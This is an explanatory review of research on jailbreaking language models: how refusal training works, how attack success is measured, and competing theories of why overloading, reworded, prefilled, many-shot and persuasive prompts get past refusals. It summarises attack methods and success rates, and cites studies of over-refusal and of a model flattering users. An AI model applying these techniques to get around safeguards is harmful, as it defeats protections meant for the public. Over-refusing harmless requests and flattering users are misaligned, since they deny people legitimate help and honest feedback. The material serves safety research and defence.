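# Adversarial prompting and cognitive overload in language models: how they cause flawed behaviour, and which defences have been tested

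## How language models learn to refuse, and what an adversarial prompt is

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies that build chatbots on these models also train them to decline some requests, such as those for help with fraud or weapons. An adversarial prompt is input written to make a model do something its developers trained it to avoid. Some adversarial prompts disguise the request, while others surround it with extra tasks, very long text or a lot to reason about. Some researchers attribute the success of the second kind to "cognitive overload", a term from psychology for demands that exceed the capacity of working memory.

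### One token at a time

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software then picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the result. The probability of a whole reply is therefore a product:

p(reply | prompt) = p(x₁ | prompt) × p(x₂ | prompt, x₁) × p(x₃ | prompt, x₁, x₂) × …

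Here x₁, x₂ and so on are the tokens of the reply. Each token depends on all the text before it, including the reply so far, so the first few words strongly affect the rest. A reply that opens with "Sorry" will probably go on to decline.

Software can pick the most probable token every time (greedy decoding), but chatbots mostly draw tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. The software divides the model's raw scores by a setting called temperature before converting them to probabilities. A lower temperature favours the most probable tokens more strongly, and a higher one makes the probabilities more even. In an invented example, a reply can open only with "Sorry" or "Sure", which have probabilities of 97% and 3% at a temperature of 1. For the same model and request, the chance of "Sure" falls to about 0.1% at a temperature of 0.5 and rises to about 15% at 2.

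Most current models are transformers, whose central mechanism is attention. At each position in the text, attention gives every earlier token a weight and combines information from those tokens in proportion to their weights, which add up to one. In "Anna lent Ben an umbrella because he had forgotten his", a well-trained model would give "Ben" a lot of weight when it processes "he". The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account at once, and it ranges from a few thousand in some small models to a million or more in large commercial ones. It has to hold the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far, any documents, and the reply in progress.

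Some models answer immediately, while reasoning models first produce step-by-step text called a reasoning trace. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science of general-purpose AI, illustrates the difference with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives high up until ground and sits dry until drowned. A model without reasoning answered "sugar cube" and explained how it fit every line. A reasoning model considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before settling on the coffee bean. The trace consists of ordinary tokens, so it takes up room in the context window and the final answer depends on it.

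### Training a model to refuse

Language models learn to refuse during post-training, the later stage of their training. In the first stage, pre-training, developers adjust the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections, until it predicts a very large body of text well. The resulting base model will continue almost any text, harmful or harmless. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant. They fine-tune it on example conversations, including harmful requests paired with refusals, and then use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards outputs that people rate highly. Nearly all leading developers also use adversarial training, in which they collect attacks and train the model to handle them properly.

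All of this training works by adjusting probabilities. After enough of it, "Sorry" becomes the likely opening of a reply to a request for a bomb recipe, but no code inside the model checks the request against a list. Companies often put separate filters around a model, and these can fail in their own ways. Since developers can train on only a sample of the ways to phrase a harmful request, they depend on the model to generalise to the rest, which it does unevenly. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, found that rewording a request as a question about the past was often enough to get an answer from leading models of the time. They point out that refusals tend to carry over from one language to another, which makes the failure to carry over between tenses surprising. Even between languages, refusals carry over unevenly. The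 *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites work in which chatbots were more likely to take harmful actions in languages with little training data.

Refusals can also vary when the wording stays fixed. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave four small open models 876 harmful prompts, 20 times each, varying the temperature and the random seed (the number that fixes the random draws). Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts changed label at least once between refusal, partial answer and full compliance. Some of that variation is noise, since 5% to 12% of prompts changed label even under greedy decoding. Larsen attributes those changes to hardware arithmetic and to inconsistency in the model that did the labelling. The instability was also concentrated in grey areas. Of the 112 copyright-related requests, 89% were unstable, while none of the 15 about self-harm were. The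 tendency to refuse is therefore strong where the harm is obvious, but it does not guarantee a refusal.

A model that reliably refuses plainly harmful requests may do much worse when they are disguised. *Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI* (Mia, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents, which are models connected to tools and memory. Without added defences, the agents gave harmful help on under 4% of plainly harmful prompts. With nine attack methods, the figure averaged 34%, and the most effective method reached 76%. The plain and attacked prompts came from different test sets, so the gap is only approximate.

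### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and the attacker's access

"Adversarial prompt" is the broad term. Suppose a user asks for 17 × 24 and adds that a famous professor always gets 418. Developers train models to give the correct answer, 408, so if the model agrees with the professor, the added claim has worked as an adversarial prompt.

A jailbreak is a type of adversarial prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. For example, if developers train a homework tutoring model to give hints and withhold solutions, a pupil who gets a solution by posing as the teacher has jailbroken the model.

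In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that the model has to process, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. One candidate has added hidden text telling the model to approve the application. The trick works because a model receives one stream of tokens with no built-in division between instructions and data. Database software has such a division, and programmers learned to use it to prevent SQL injection, a similar attack. David C thinks prompt injection may never have an equally complete fix.

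The terms "injection" and "jailbreak" overlap. Mia and colleagues count an injection as a jailbreak only when it gets past an explicit safety policy. By that rule, the CV trick would count only if the recruiter's system had a policy against the action described in the hidden text.

What an attacker can do depends on their access to the model. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes white-box attackers as knowing a model's architecture and parameters, while black-box attackers can only send it queries. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights, has white-box access to it. They can calculate which added characters most increase the chance that the model complies, or retrain it until it stops refusing, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Attackers of a closed model can see only its replies. They can also develop an attack on an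 open model and try it on a closed one, but the results vary. In tests by Andriushchenko and Flammarion, strings optimised on the open model Vicuna succeeded on 47% of requests to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1% of requests to its successor GPT-4o.

### What counts as flawed behaviour

Harmful compliance, in which a model gives help it should have refused, gets most of the attention. Prompts can also lead a model to produce biased or false content. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a mild case in which a user shows a model a haiku with the wrong number of syllables and the model only praises it. This kind of flattery can arise when developers train models on human approval. Sometimes a prompt makes the answers worse, as when a model that can normally multiply two numbers gets the product wrong because the prompt contains five other tasks.

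Over-refusal, declining harmless requests, is the opposite error to complying with harmful ones, and attempts to reduce one error easily increase the other. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on a mix of ordinary conversations and refusals of harmful requests reworded in the past tense. Before fine-tuning, the rewording succeeded on 74% of harmful requests, and the model declined 3% of borderline but harmless ones. When refusals made up 2% of the training mix, the rewording succeeded on 24% of harmful requests and the model declined 6% of the harmless ones. At 5%, the rewording stopped working altogether, but the model declined 22% of the harmless requests. At 30%, it declined 61%.

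### Attack success rate

Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests for which an attack worked. This rate depends heavily on the judge, which is the rule, model or person that decides whether the attack worked.

Dong, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Harnessing Task Overload for Scalable Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models*, ran the past-tense rewording against Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, as a comparison for their own overloading attack. The rewording succeeded on 43% of requests when scored by a keyword rule, but on only 6% when the larger Llama 3 70B was the judge.

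The keyword rule looks for phrases typical of refusals, such as "I cannot", and counts the attack as successful if it finds none. (The paper's appendix swaps the labels, evidently by mistake.) The model judge was told to count a reply as unsafe only if it contained harmful content that answered the request in specific detail. The keyword rule therefore counts a rambling reply or a harmless history lesson as a success, while the model judge does not. That probably accounts for much of the gap, though Dong and colleagues do not break it down. Model judges also disagree with each other. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion ran the same attack on the same model, with 20 rewordings per request, they got a success rate of 32% from a keyword rule, 9% from Llama 3 70B and 27% from GPT-4.

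Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) examined the causes of such a gap in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. They translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic and sent them to three small models. The keyword rule gave this method a success rate of 96.0%, the highest of eight attacks, while a model judge gave it 2.7%, the lowest. When they read 50 of one model's replies, they found that 31 were just the request translated back into English. On an attack based on fiction, however, the model judge gave a higher score (37%) than a third judge, a trained classifier, which gave it zero.

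A judge's mistakes can even create a difference between two systems that are equally safe. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the expected rate as

measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where α is the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Let α be 50% for both systems, and let the judge be right about 80% of the replies from each. If its TPR and FPR are 90% and 30% on one system, the measured rate is 60%. If they are 76% and 16% on the other, it is 46%.

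Success is also harder to judge in long conversations, because a model may give useful information before refusing the final request. *MT-JailBench* (2026), a benchmark for attacks spread over several turns, compared the success rate originally reported for each attack with the rate when three judges all had to agree. The rates dropped most for attacks whose original judges were permissive.

Then there is the number of tries. Researchers commonly count a request as broken if any one of K attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

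1 − (1 − p)^K

If each try has a 1% chance of success, Nguyen and colleagues calculate, 90 tries have about a 60% chance of producing at least one success, although no single try is more effective. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison in which one attack scored 89% and another 31%, but the first was scored on the best of 392 replies to each request and the second on only one. They also sent 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each at a high temperature, and got at least one success on 83% of them. In an earlier study of that model, the best of 17 jailbreaks had scored 88%. The judges were not identical, and some of the 160 requests were hardly harmful, but repeating an unaltered request is clearly a strong competitor to jailbreaks.

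In practice, repeated tries are not independent draws with one fixed probability of success. On GPT-4o, Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured 57% success after one past-tense rewording and 88% after twenty. If every request had the same independent 57% chance on each try, practically all of them would have succeeded within twenty tries. Some requests must have been far harder to get through than others, which the average success rate doesn't show.

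Sampling more replies per request gives a lenient judge more chances to mark a harmless one as harmful. Nguyen and colleagues asked Llama 2 7B each of 50 unaltered requests 100 times. Every request had at least one "success" by the keyword rule, and half did by the model judge. When the researchers read the replies, they put the figure at roughly 42%. They hypothesise that training makes harmful replies less likely but does not rule them out. An informal reading of replies from one small, old model cannot settle this, though it fits what Larsen observed in newer models.

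### Kinds of evidence

A single recorded jailbreak proves that a model can fail. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish this use of attacks from their use as measurements, which requires far more care. Research on overload needs attacks for both purposes.

A theory can offer a reason why a prompt should work and predict what follows if that reason is right, but it takes a controlled experiment to show whether the prediction holds. If researchers change one feature of a prompt, such as the number of extra tasks, and hold the rest fixed, they can attribute a change in refusals to that feature, at least for the models tested. This doesn't show what happened inside the model. To find that out, researchers measure the model's internal activity while it processes a prompt, and sometimes alter that activity to see whether refusals change. They need access to the model's weights to do this, so most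 of the work uses open models.

Researchers who observe deployed systems study commercial products with their filters in place and real people attacking them. They have less control in these studies, because companies change their products without notice and outsiders rarely learn how many attempts failed. Tests of defences show which ones stop an attack and how much over-refusal they cause, though a defence that stops known attacks may still fail against one designed to get around it. These tests also check the theories indirectly, because if overload causes the failures, reducing the load should restore the refusals.

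## Theories of why adversarial and overloading prompts work

A prompt that asks for five things at once is longer and more demanding than a plain request. It also looks less like the examples in safety training, and it may push the harmful part of the reply further back. Researchers have used each of these differences to explain why models fail to refuse. The explanations can all be partly true, and some papers apply two of them to one attack.

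### Conflicting goals and gaps in safety training

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, offered two explanations that many later papers start from.

One theory is called competing objectives. Developers train a model to predict text and follow instructions as well as to avoid harm, and a prompt can make these goals conflict. An attacker might tell the model to open its reply with a cheerful phrase. The instruction is harmless, so training favours following it, and text that opens cheerfully seldom continues with a refusal. In a test of 32 harmful requests, OpenAI's GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 22% when a prompt of this kind was used, and to 3% when the requests were unaltered. When the researchers changed the phrase to "Hello!", the figure fell to 6%. That is a difference between seven requests and two, which is weak evidence, but a second comparison also supports the theory.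 Telling GPT-4 to avoid the usual wording of refusals worked on 25% of the requests, and reversing those rules worked on none.

The other explanation is mismatched generalisation. Pre-training covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can have skills that its refusals don't extend to. Wei and colleagues encoded requests in Base64, a standard way of rewriting data as a string of letters, digits and symbols. GPT-4 could read the code and gave harmful answers to 34% of the requests. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to only 3%, mostly because it couldn't make sense of the input. The past-tense rewording that Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested also fits this explanation.

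Wei and colleagues argue that larger models do not solve either problem. The goals conflict because of what developers train for, regardless of the model's size, and safety training has to cover more skills in a more capable model.

Wei and colleagues also tested an early attack similar to the overload attacks, which surrounded the harmful request with unrelated ones. It worked on 44% of requests to GPT-4 and 47% to Claude v1.3. A version with a single unrelated request, which the prompt then withdrew, worked on 19% and 0% respectively. The prompt with more tasks drew harmful answers more often, but the two prompts also differed in length and in where the harmful answer came. Wei and colleagues attributed the attack's success to mismatched generalisation, because safety training is unlikely to include many strings of unrelated requests.

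One weakness of that explanation is that it fits almost any successful prompt, since almost all of them are unusual in some way. It explains little unless someone can say in advance what safety training covered. Wei and colleagues could not inspect the training of the commercial models they attacked, and they describe their confirmation as indirect. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described the reasons for such failures as "insufficiently understood". *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests mismatched generalisation by combining attacks that a model resists one at a time, on the reasoning that a combination is less like anything in the model's training. However, combined attacks tend to be longer and more demanding, so their success would also fit the overload theory.

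### Safety in the first few tokens

A model can look safe in ordinary tests even if training has changed little beyond the opening of its replies. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, split the probability of a harmful reply h to a request x into two factors:

p(h | x) = p(first token of h | x) × p(rest of h | x, first token of h)

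The probability of a harmful reply is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token. Training can make this product tiny by lowering only the first probability. Suppose the first falls from 50% to 0.01% while the second stays at 90%. The harmful reply will almost never appear in testing, but anyone who gets the model past the first token will see it 90% of the time. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment.

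They looked for it in two small open models, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, by comparing each safety-trained version with its base model on the same harmful replies. At every token they computed the KL divergence, a measure of how much the two versions' predicted probabilities differed, and found it was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. They then started the base models' replies with a refusal. With the opening "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for the Llama base model and from 85.4% to 1.0% for the Gemma one, close to the rates for the safety-trained versions.

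In prefilling, an attacker writes the first words of the model's reply and lets the model continue. The safety-trained Llama model refused nearly all harmful requests when it wrote its own openings. When the attacker supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the model continued with harmful content in 42% of cases. With forty tokens, the rate rose to 57%.

Qi and colleagues trace the problem to the training data. People who write example conversations don't naturally begin a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal gets little practice at recovering from a harmful opening. The researchers supplied that practice by fine-tuning Llama on 256 examples that began harmfully and then turned into refusals, mixed with ordinary conversations. Prefilling then worked in only 3% to 5% of cases. Success with optimised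 strings, which aim for a compliant opening, fell from 36.5% to 18.4% on the same requests. Either the extra training only partly extended safe behaviour beyond the opening, or those strings also exploit another weakness.

Shallowness therefore results from how developers train a model. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that a staged training order roughly tripled the total suppression of unsafe tokens, with large gains well past the opening of a reply. A model that continues a harmful answer may still have an internal sign of the harm. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), researchers inserted the tokens that normally mark the start of an assistant's turn into the middle of replies. The model's activations at those tokens separated harmful replies from harmless ones more clearly as the replies got longer, but this information did not reliably lead to a refusal.

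This theory could explain why some overloading prompts work without assuming that the model runs short of capacity. If a model writes out several harmless tasks first, the harmful answer may begin hundreds of tokens into the reply, where shallow training has little influence. If this explanation is right, the prompt should work much less often when the model does the same tasks after the answer.

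### Cognitive load in people

The overload theory comes from educational psychology. John Sweller first described cognitive load theory in full in *Cognitive Load During Problem Solving* (1988), where he argued that conventional problem solving takes up processing capacity that students need for learning general patterns. Sweller, van Merrienboer and Paas set out the modern version in *Cognitive Architecture and Instructional Design* (2019).

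People process new information in working memory, which can hold only a little at a time, and only briefly. *Advancing the study of solving linear equations with negative pronumerals*, a study of algebra teaching, cites two classic estimates of its capacity, about seven units and about four. Long-term memory has no such limit, and when people retrieve organised knowledge from it, the limits of working memory effectively disappear. Sweller and colleagues give the example of the word "characteristics", which is one element to a fluent reader but many separate squiggles to someone learning to read English.

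The theory distinguishes three kinds of load:

- Intrinsic load comes from the complexity of the material, given what the learner already knows. It rises with the number of elements that a person has to consider together.
- Extraneous load comes from the way a teacher presents the material, for example by putting a diagram and its labels on different pages.
- Germane load is the working memory that a learner devotes to the intrinsic difficulty of the material.

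In 1998 Sweller and colleagues counted germane load as a third part of total cognitive load, alongside intrinsic and extraneous load, and held that it replaced extraneous load when teaching improved. If so, better teaching should have left the total unchanged, but many studies found that it fell. Sweller and colleagues now say that germane load only redistributes resources. Overload occurs when intrinsic and extraneous load together exceed the capacity of working memory.

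They also acknowledge that many early experiments never measured load. Researchers used the theory to design teaching methods and took better learning as support for it. Those who study language models often reason similarly, taking successful jailbreaks as evidence of overload.

### Does a language model have a working memory?

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Overload*, applied the theory to jailbreaks. They counted three kinds of prompt as overloading: requests in languages unlike English, requests with sensitive words replaced by milder ones, and puzzles that give an outcome and ask what could have led to it. Their explanations are often the same as those in *Jailbroken*. They introduce the puzzles as a "competing objective" for safety checks, and they suspect that mild wording works because some models detect harm mainly from surface features of words. Replacing a word with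 a milder one barely makes a sentence harder to process, so when that alone stops a model from refusing, a gap in safety training is a simpler explanation than overload.

Upadhayay, Behzadan and Karbasi (2024), in *Cognitive Overload Attack*, follow the psychology more closely. They define intrinsic load as the complexity of a task relative to what a model learned in training. Extraneous load is any irrelevant text that the prompt contains or that the model has to write, such as a multiplication table before a translation. Germane load is the effort a model puts into the task itself, such as by restating it and breaking it into parts.

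Psychologists sometimes measure cognitive load by giving people two tasks at once and measuring how much their performance on one drops. Upadhayay and colleagues adapted this method by having a model complete extra tasks before the one they scored. They propose that the extra tasks use up most of the model's working memory, so the model falls back on what it learned in pre-training, which takes less effort than applying safety rules. *Working Memory Attack on LLMs* describes the same kind of experiment and measures load by the number of irrelevant tokens the model produces before the scored task.

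Measuring the load of a task is a serious difficulty because load depends on prior knowledge, and Upadhayay and colleagues concede that they don't know what the models already know. If researchers infer load from a drop in performance, they cannot then use load to explain the drop. Counting irrelevant tokens avoids this circularity, but the count also rises with the length of the text and the delay before the answer. And 213 of the 232 successes against Claude 3 Opus came at the lightest load, which is hard to reconcile with the theory that the attacks work by exhausting the model's capacity. Upadhayay and colleagues also cite competing objectives and mismatched generalisation as explanations.

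It is also unclear which part of a model would correspond to working memory. Upadhayay and colleagues compare it to the limited context window, but people lose new information unless they rehearse it, while every token in the window stays available unchanged. A model can also fail to refuse a harmful prompt long before the window is full.

Computation is also a poor match for the idea of a shared resource that an extra task could use up at the expense of safety. A transformer puts each token through the same layers with the same weights, so the computation per token is roughly fixed, though it grows somewhat with the length of the context because attention has more earlier tokens to compare. An extra task adds tokens, which bring their own computation. The fixed amount per token is still a limit, since some problems are too hard for a model to solve without writing down intermediate steps.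 But a hard sum earlier in a reply does not reduce the computation available at the token where a refusal would begin. Researchers know of no shared resource that safety and the task compete for.

Attention is the closest candidate for a limited capacity that these prompts could exhaust, because its weights must add up to one. *United Minds or Isolated Agents?* (2025) compares human working memory with a model's "attention budget". *Limitations of Normalization in Attention Mechanism* (2025) describes attention as a selector with limited capacity. It works well while the relevant tokens are a small fraction of the context, but when their number grows in proportion to the context, the selected tokens become harder to distinguish from the rest. This limit concerns token selection in general and is not specific to safety. *Cognitive Load Limits in Large Language Models* (2025), which also applies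 Sweller's theory to models, notes warnings against directly equating human and machine cognition. For now, "overload" is mainly a name for a kind of prompt and its effects, and it would explain more if researchers could identify the capacity that runs out.

### How length dilutes attention

The dilution theory needs no analogy with people. Attention computes its weights from a score s for each token, using a function called softmax:

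weight of token i = exp(sᵢ) / [exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(s_N)]

If all N tokens have equal attention scores, each gets a weight of 1/N. A 50-token request then gets 5% of the attention in a context of 1,000 tokens, and 0.1% in a context of 50,000. If a refusal depends on information from the request, adding harmless text could be enough to weaken it.

Scores are rarely equal, though. Let every token of the request score higher than every other token by an amount Δ. The request's share becomes

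share = 50 × exp(Δ) / [50 × exp(Δ) + N − 50]

To get back to 5% at 50,000 tokens, exp(Δ) has to be about 53, so Δ has to be about 4. At a million tokens, exp(Δ) has to be about 1,053, so Δ has to be about 7. A context twenty times longer therefore requires only about 3 more points of advantage. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) and *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) give the general rule that the advantage needed to hold a fixed share grows with the logarithm of the context length.

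A model can avoid dilution at a given length by learning to score the request highly enough, but it cannot do so at every length. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that if scores stay within fixed bounds, every token's weight must shrink towards zero as the context grows. If the bounds allowed a maximum score advantage of 10, the 50 tokens could hold their 5% up to a context of about 21 million tokens. With a maximum of 2, they could hold it only up to about 7,000. Some attention also goes to "sinks", tokens that attract a lot of weight whatever they contain. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) points out that losing a fixed share to sinks hurts more in a long context, where each remaining token already gets less.

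*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) identifies dilution as the cause of models' failures to find the right document in contexts of about a million tokens. As remedies, it studies adjusting softmax so that it sharpens as the collection grows, and restricting attention to a shortlist of documents. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* replaces softmax with a function that can give low-scoring tokens a weight of exactly zero, so that the relevant tokens keep their share of attention at any length.

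However, failing to find a document is different from failing to refuse. For a jailbreak to succeed, the model has to understand the request well enough to answer it. If attention to the request faded, the answer should get worse along with the refusal. The dilution theory therefore also has to claim that the signal for refusing fades sooner than the information needed for answering. The overload theory must likewise explain why the model stops refusing but can still answer. Upadhayay and colleagues suppose that safety rules take more effort to apply than pre-training knowledge, but they do not measure that effort.

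### Learning from examples in the prompt

Some long prompts contain examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. This is many-shot jailbreaking, and it may work because models learn from examples in their context without any change to their weights. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) writes this learning out as Bayesian inference, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence:

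P(θ | examples) ∝ P(θ) × P(y₁ | x₁, θ) × P(y₂ | x₂, θ) × …

Here θ is a possible pattern of behaviour, P(θ) is its probability before any examples, and each example pairs a request x with a reply y. The examples raise the probability of patterns that make them likely and lower the probability of the others.

Suppose the homework tutor, which should give hints and withhold solutions, starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of hints. Suppose also that each example of a tutor giving a solution is twice as likely under the "solutions" pattern as under the "hints" pattern. Ten examples make the odds about even, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Twenty make them about 1,000 to 1 in favour of solutions. If the developer trains the tutor harder and raises the starting odds to a million to 1, twenty examples make them about even. Safety training that only changes the starting odds can therefore delay this kind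 of failure but not prevent it.

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, tested the idea by training models to suppress a behaviour and then adding examples to the prompt to bring it back. Their Bayesian formula accurately predicted when the behaviour returned, but in tests on GPT-2 models it was about as accurate as existing formulas with no Bayesian basis. The results show that examples have a predictable effect, but they don't establish whether the models carry out anything like Bayesian inference.

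The Bayesian theory explains these attacks mainly by what the added text contains. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026), which studies models that process both text and images, uses the theory to predict that a larger share of harmful examples will raise the success rate even when the total number of examples stays the same. The overload and dilution theories don't predict this without further assumptions.

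Another version of the theory treats the examples as a temporary form of fine-tuning. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, placed between 1 and 16 harmful examples before a fixed request and recorded the activations of two small open models. As the number rose, the activations moved steadily from the region typical of harmful requests towards the region typical of harmless ones. The researchers approximate the movement as

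shift in Z ≈ −(η / N) × Σ (∇Z × ∇Lᵢ)

where Z is the activation for the request, η is the size of a training step, N is the number of examples and Lᵢ is the model's error on example i. The symbol ∇ stands for the rate of change as the weights change. In words, the examples move the activation in the direction that training on them would.

Chen and colleagues call this a proof, but it rests on the assumption that the examples act like a small training step. They then work out where such a step would lead. The formula averages over the examples, so it does not by itself explain why adding examples increases the effect. They see the steady drift as evidence that the attack involves more than distraction, which is plausible. However, each added example also lengthened the context, so a comparison with harmless examples of equal length would be a better test.

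### What each theory predicts

Many experiments change several features at once. In *Path Drift in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), for example, the prompts in the high-load group were also longer and more repetitive than those in the low-load group. To compare the theories, a researcher would have to vary four features separately:

- **Load:** how demanding the extra tasks are, with the amount of text held constant.
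- **Length:** the amount of neutral text that asks nothing of the model.
- **Relevance:** whether the added text contains examples of harmful compliance or neutral material of the same length.
- **Position:** where the request stands in the prompt, or how far into the reply the answer begins.

The separation can't be perfect. For example, Upadhayay and colleagues count irrelevant text as load, so by their definition length and load rise together. The table shows the change in harmful compliance that each theory predicts in its simplest form. Few of the papers state all four predictions, and several entries are inferences.

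| Theory | More load | More length | More relevance | Changed position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competing objectives | No change, unless the tasks include instructions that conflict with refusing | No change | Rises if the examples add pressure to comply | Little change |
| Mismatched generalisation | Rises if the tasks are unlike those in safety training, however easy they are | Rises beyond the lengths that safety training covered | Rises if the format of the examples is unfamiliar | Rises if safety training seldom put requests in that place |
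| Shallow safety training | No change if the answer still comes first | No change if only the prompt grows | Rises if the examples make a compliant opening more likely | Rises when the answer starts later in the reply |
| Cognitive overload | Rises, and performance on harmless tasks falls | Rises if irrelevant text counts as load | No special effect of harmful examples | Rises when the extra tasks come before the answer |
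| Dilution | No change, unless the tasks draw more attention away from the request | Rises, unless the model scores the request highly enough | No special effect of harmful examples | Rises if the request moves to a place that gets less attention |
| Learning from examples | No change | No change from neutral text | Rises with the number and share of harmful examples | The order of the examples is irrelevant in the simple Bayesian version, but may matter if they act like training steps |

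## Experiments that reword or reframe a request

An attacker can get past a refusal without giving the model much extra work, for example by changing who seems to be asking or rewriting the request as verse. Such prompts are the baseline for judging the overload theory, because if they succeed as often as prompts full of extra tasks, a refusal can fail without overload.

### Role-play and conflicting instructions

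In a role-play attack, the user asks the model to answer as a character who would not refuse, or places the request inside a story. In other attacks, the user tells the model to ignore its earlier instructions, or claims authority they don't have. Competing objectives could explain both kinds, since training rewards a model for following instructions and staying in character as well as for refusing harmful requests. In *Summon a demon and bind it*, a study of people who attack language models, one participant said a fake administrator's command in capital letters was enough to break a content filter.

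Fixed tricks like these now rarely work on the strongest models. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) attacked three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests. An attempt counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the reply harmful. Six fixed templates, including role-play, an encyclopedia-article format and encodings, together succeeded in 80 of 46,956 attempts on Opus 4.8 (0.17%) and 17 of 46,956 on Fable 5 (0.04%). In 2023, Wei and colleagues found simple tricks far more effective on GPT-4.

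Developers can train on public templates, so these low rates don't show that role-play in general has stopped working. The successful attacks in Franco's tests mostly gave a believable context for the particular request, such as a novelist writing a violent scene or a compliance team studying fraud.

### Persuasion

Persuasive prompts change the social setting of a request. *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary study by researchers at the Wharton School and elsewhere, tested seven principles of influence that the psychologist Robert Cialdini had described in people. The study used 28,000 conversations with GPT-4o mini. Some requests were for restricted chemistry, and others asked the model to insult the user. The model insulted the user 32% of the time when the prompt said that someone with no knowledge of AI had promised its help, and 72% of the time when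 the promise was attributed to a world-famous AI developer. Across all the principles and requests, persuasion raised compliance from 33% to 72%.

The main study used newer models and a harder request. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all with reasoning switched on, how to make six regulated substances. They drew the substances from official US lists, one from each category, and kept to those that the models sometimes explained and sometimes refused to explain in a pilot. For each principle they wrote a persuasive prompt and a control prompt of similar length, tone and context. They ran every combination of model, substance, principle and prompt type 500 times:

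3 × 6 × 7 × 2 × 500 = 126,000 conversations

A judge model graded each reply as no compliance, partial compliance (some chemistry, but without details such as quantities) or full compliance. According to Dolan (2026), in *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*, two human raters checked a random sample of 70 conversations. The judge model's grades correlated with theirs at about 0.73. Full or partial compliance rose from 35.3% with the control prompts to 51.3% with the persuasive ones.

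| Principle | What the persuasive version changed | Control | Persuasive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | A famous scientist asks, instead of a stranger | 25% | 35% |
| Commitment | The model has just answered an easier, related question | 47% | 83% |
| Liking | The user praises the model | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | The user has gone to more trouble to help the model | 24% | 31% |
| Scarcity | Time is running out | 54% | 63% |
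| Social proof | Other people commonly do the same | 57% | 76% |
| Unity | A relative asks, instead of a stranger | 23% | 45% |

Compliance rose for every principle on every model, and 19 of the 21 increases were statistically significant. Most of the paired prompts differed by only a few words, so the study is strong evidence that wording alone can change whether a model refuses. Extra cognitive load is unlikely to explain why a model responds differently when the same request comes from a sister instead of a stranger.

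Persuasive prompts got more compliance than their matched controls, but often not more than the bare question. The bare question, which was the control for commitment, got compliance 47% of the time, and four of the seven persuasive prompts got less. The settings that the researchers built around the question may have made the models more cautious, so that persuasion recovered only part of the lost compliance. Meincke and colleagues warn against ranking the principles, because the effects depended heavily on how they worded each one.

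Commitment had the largest effect, but it also changed the conversation the most. The persuasive version included an earlier example of the model complying, so learning from that example could also explain the rise in compliance.

Meincke and colleagues suggest that persuasion works because models pick up human social patterns from their training text, and human feedback then rewards polite and cooperative replies. Their experiment did not test this explanation. Two of the researchers told Dolan that compliance falls sharply when newer models detect a tactic, so they had to hide the time pressure among routine details. They also said that citing a survey of people made a model more likely to comply, while citing a survey of AIs had no effect. This is consistent with models learning the habit from human text, but it is only an informal observation.

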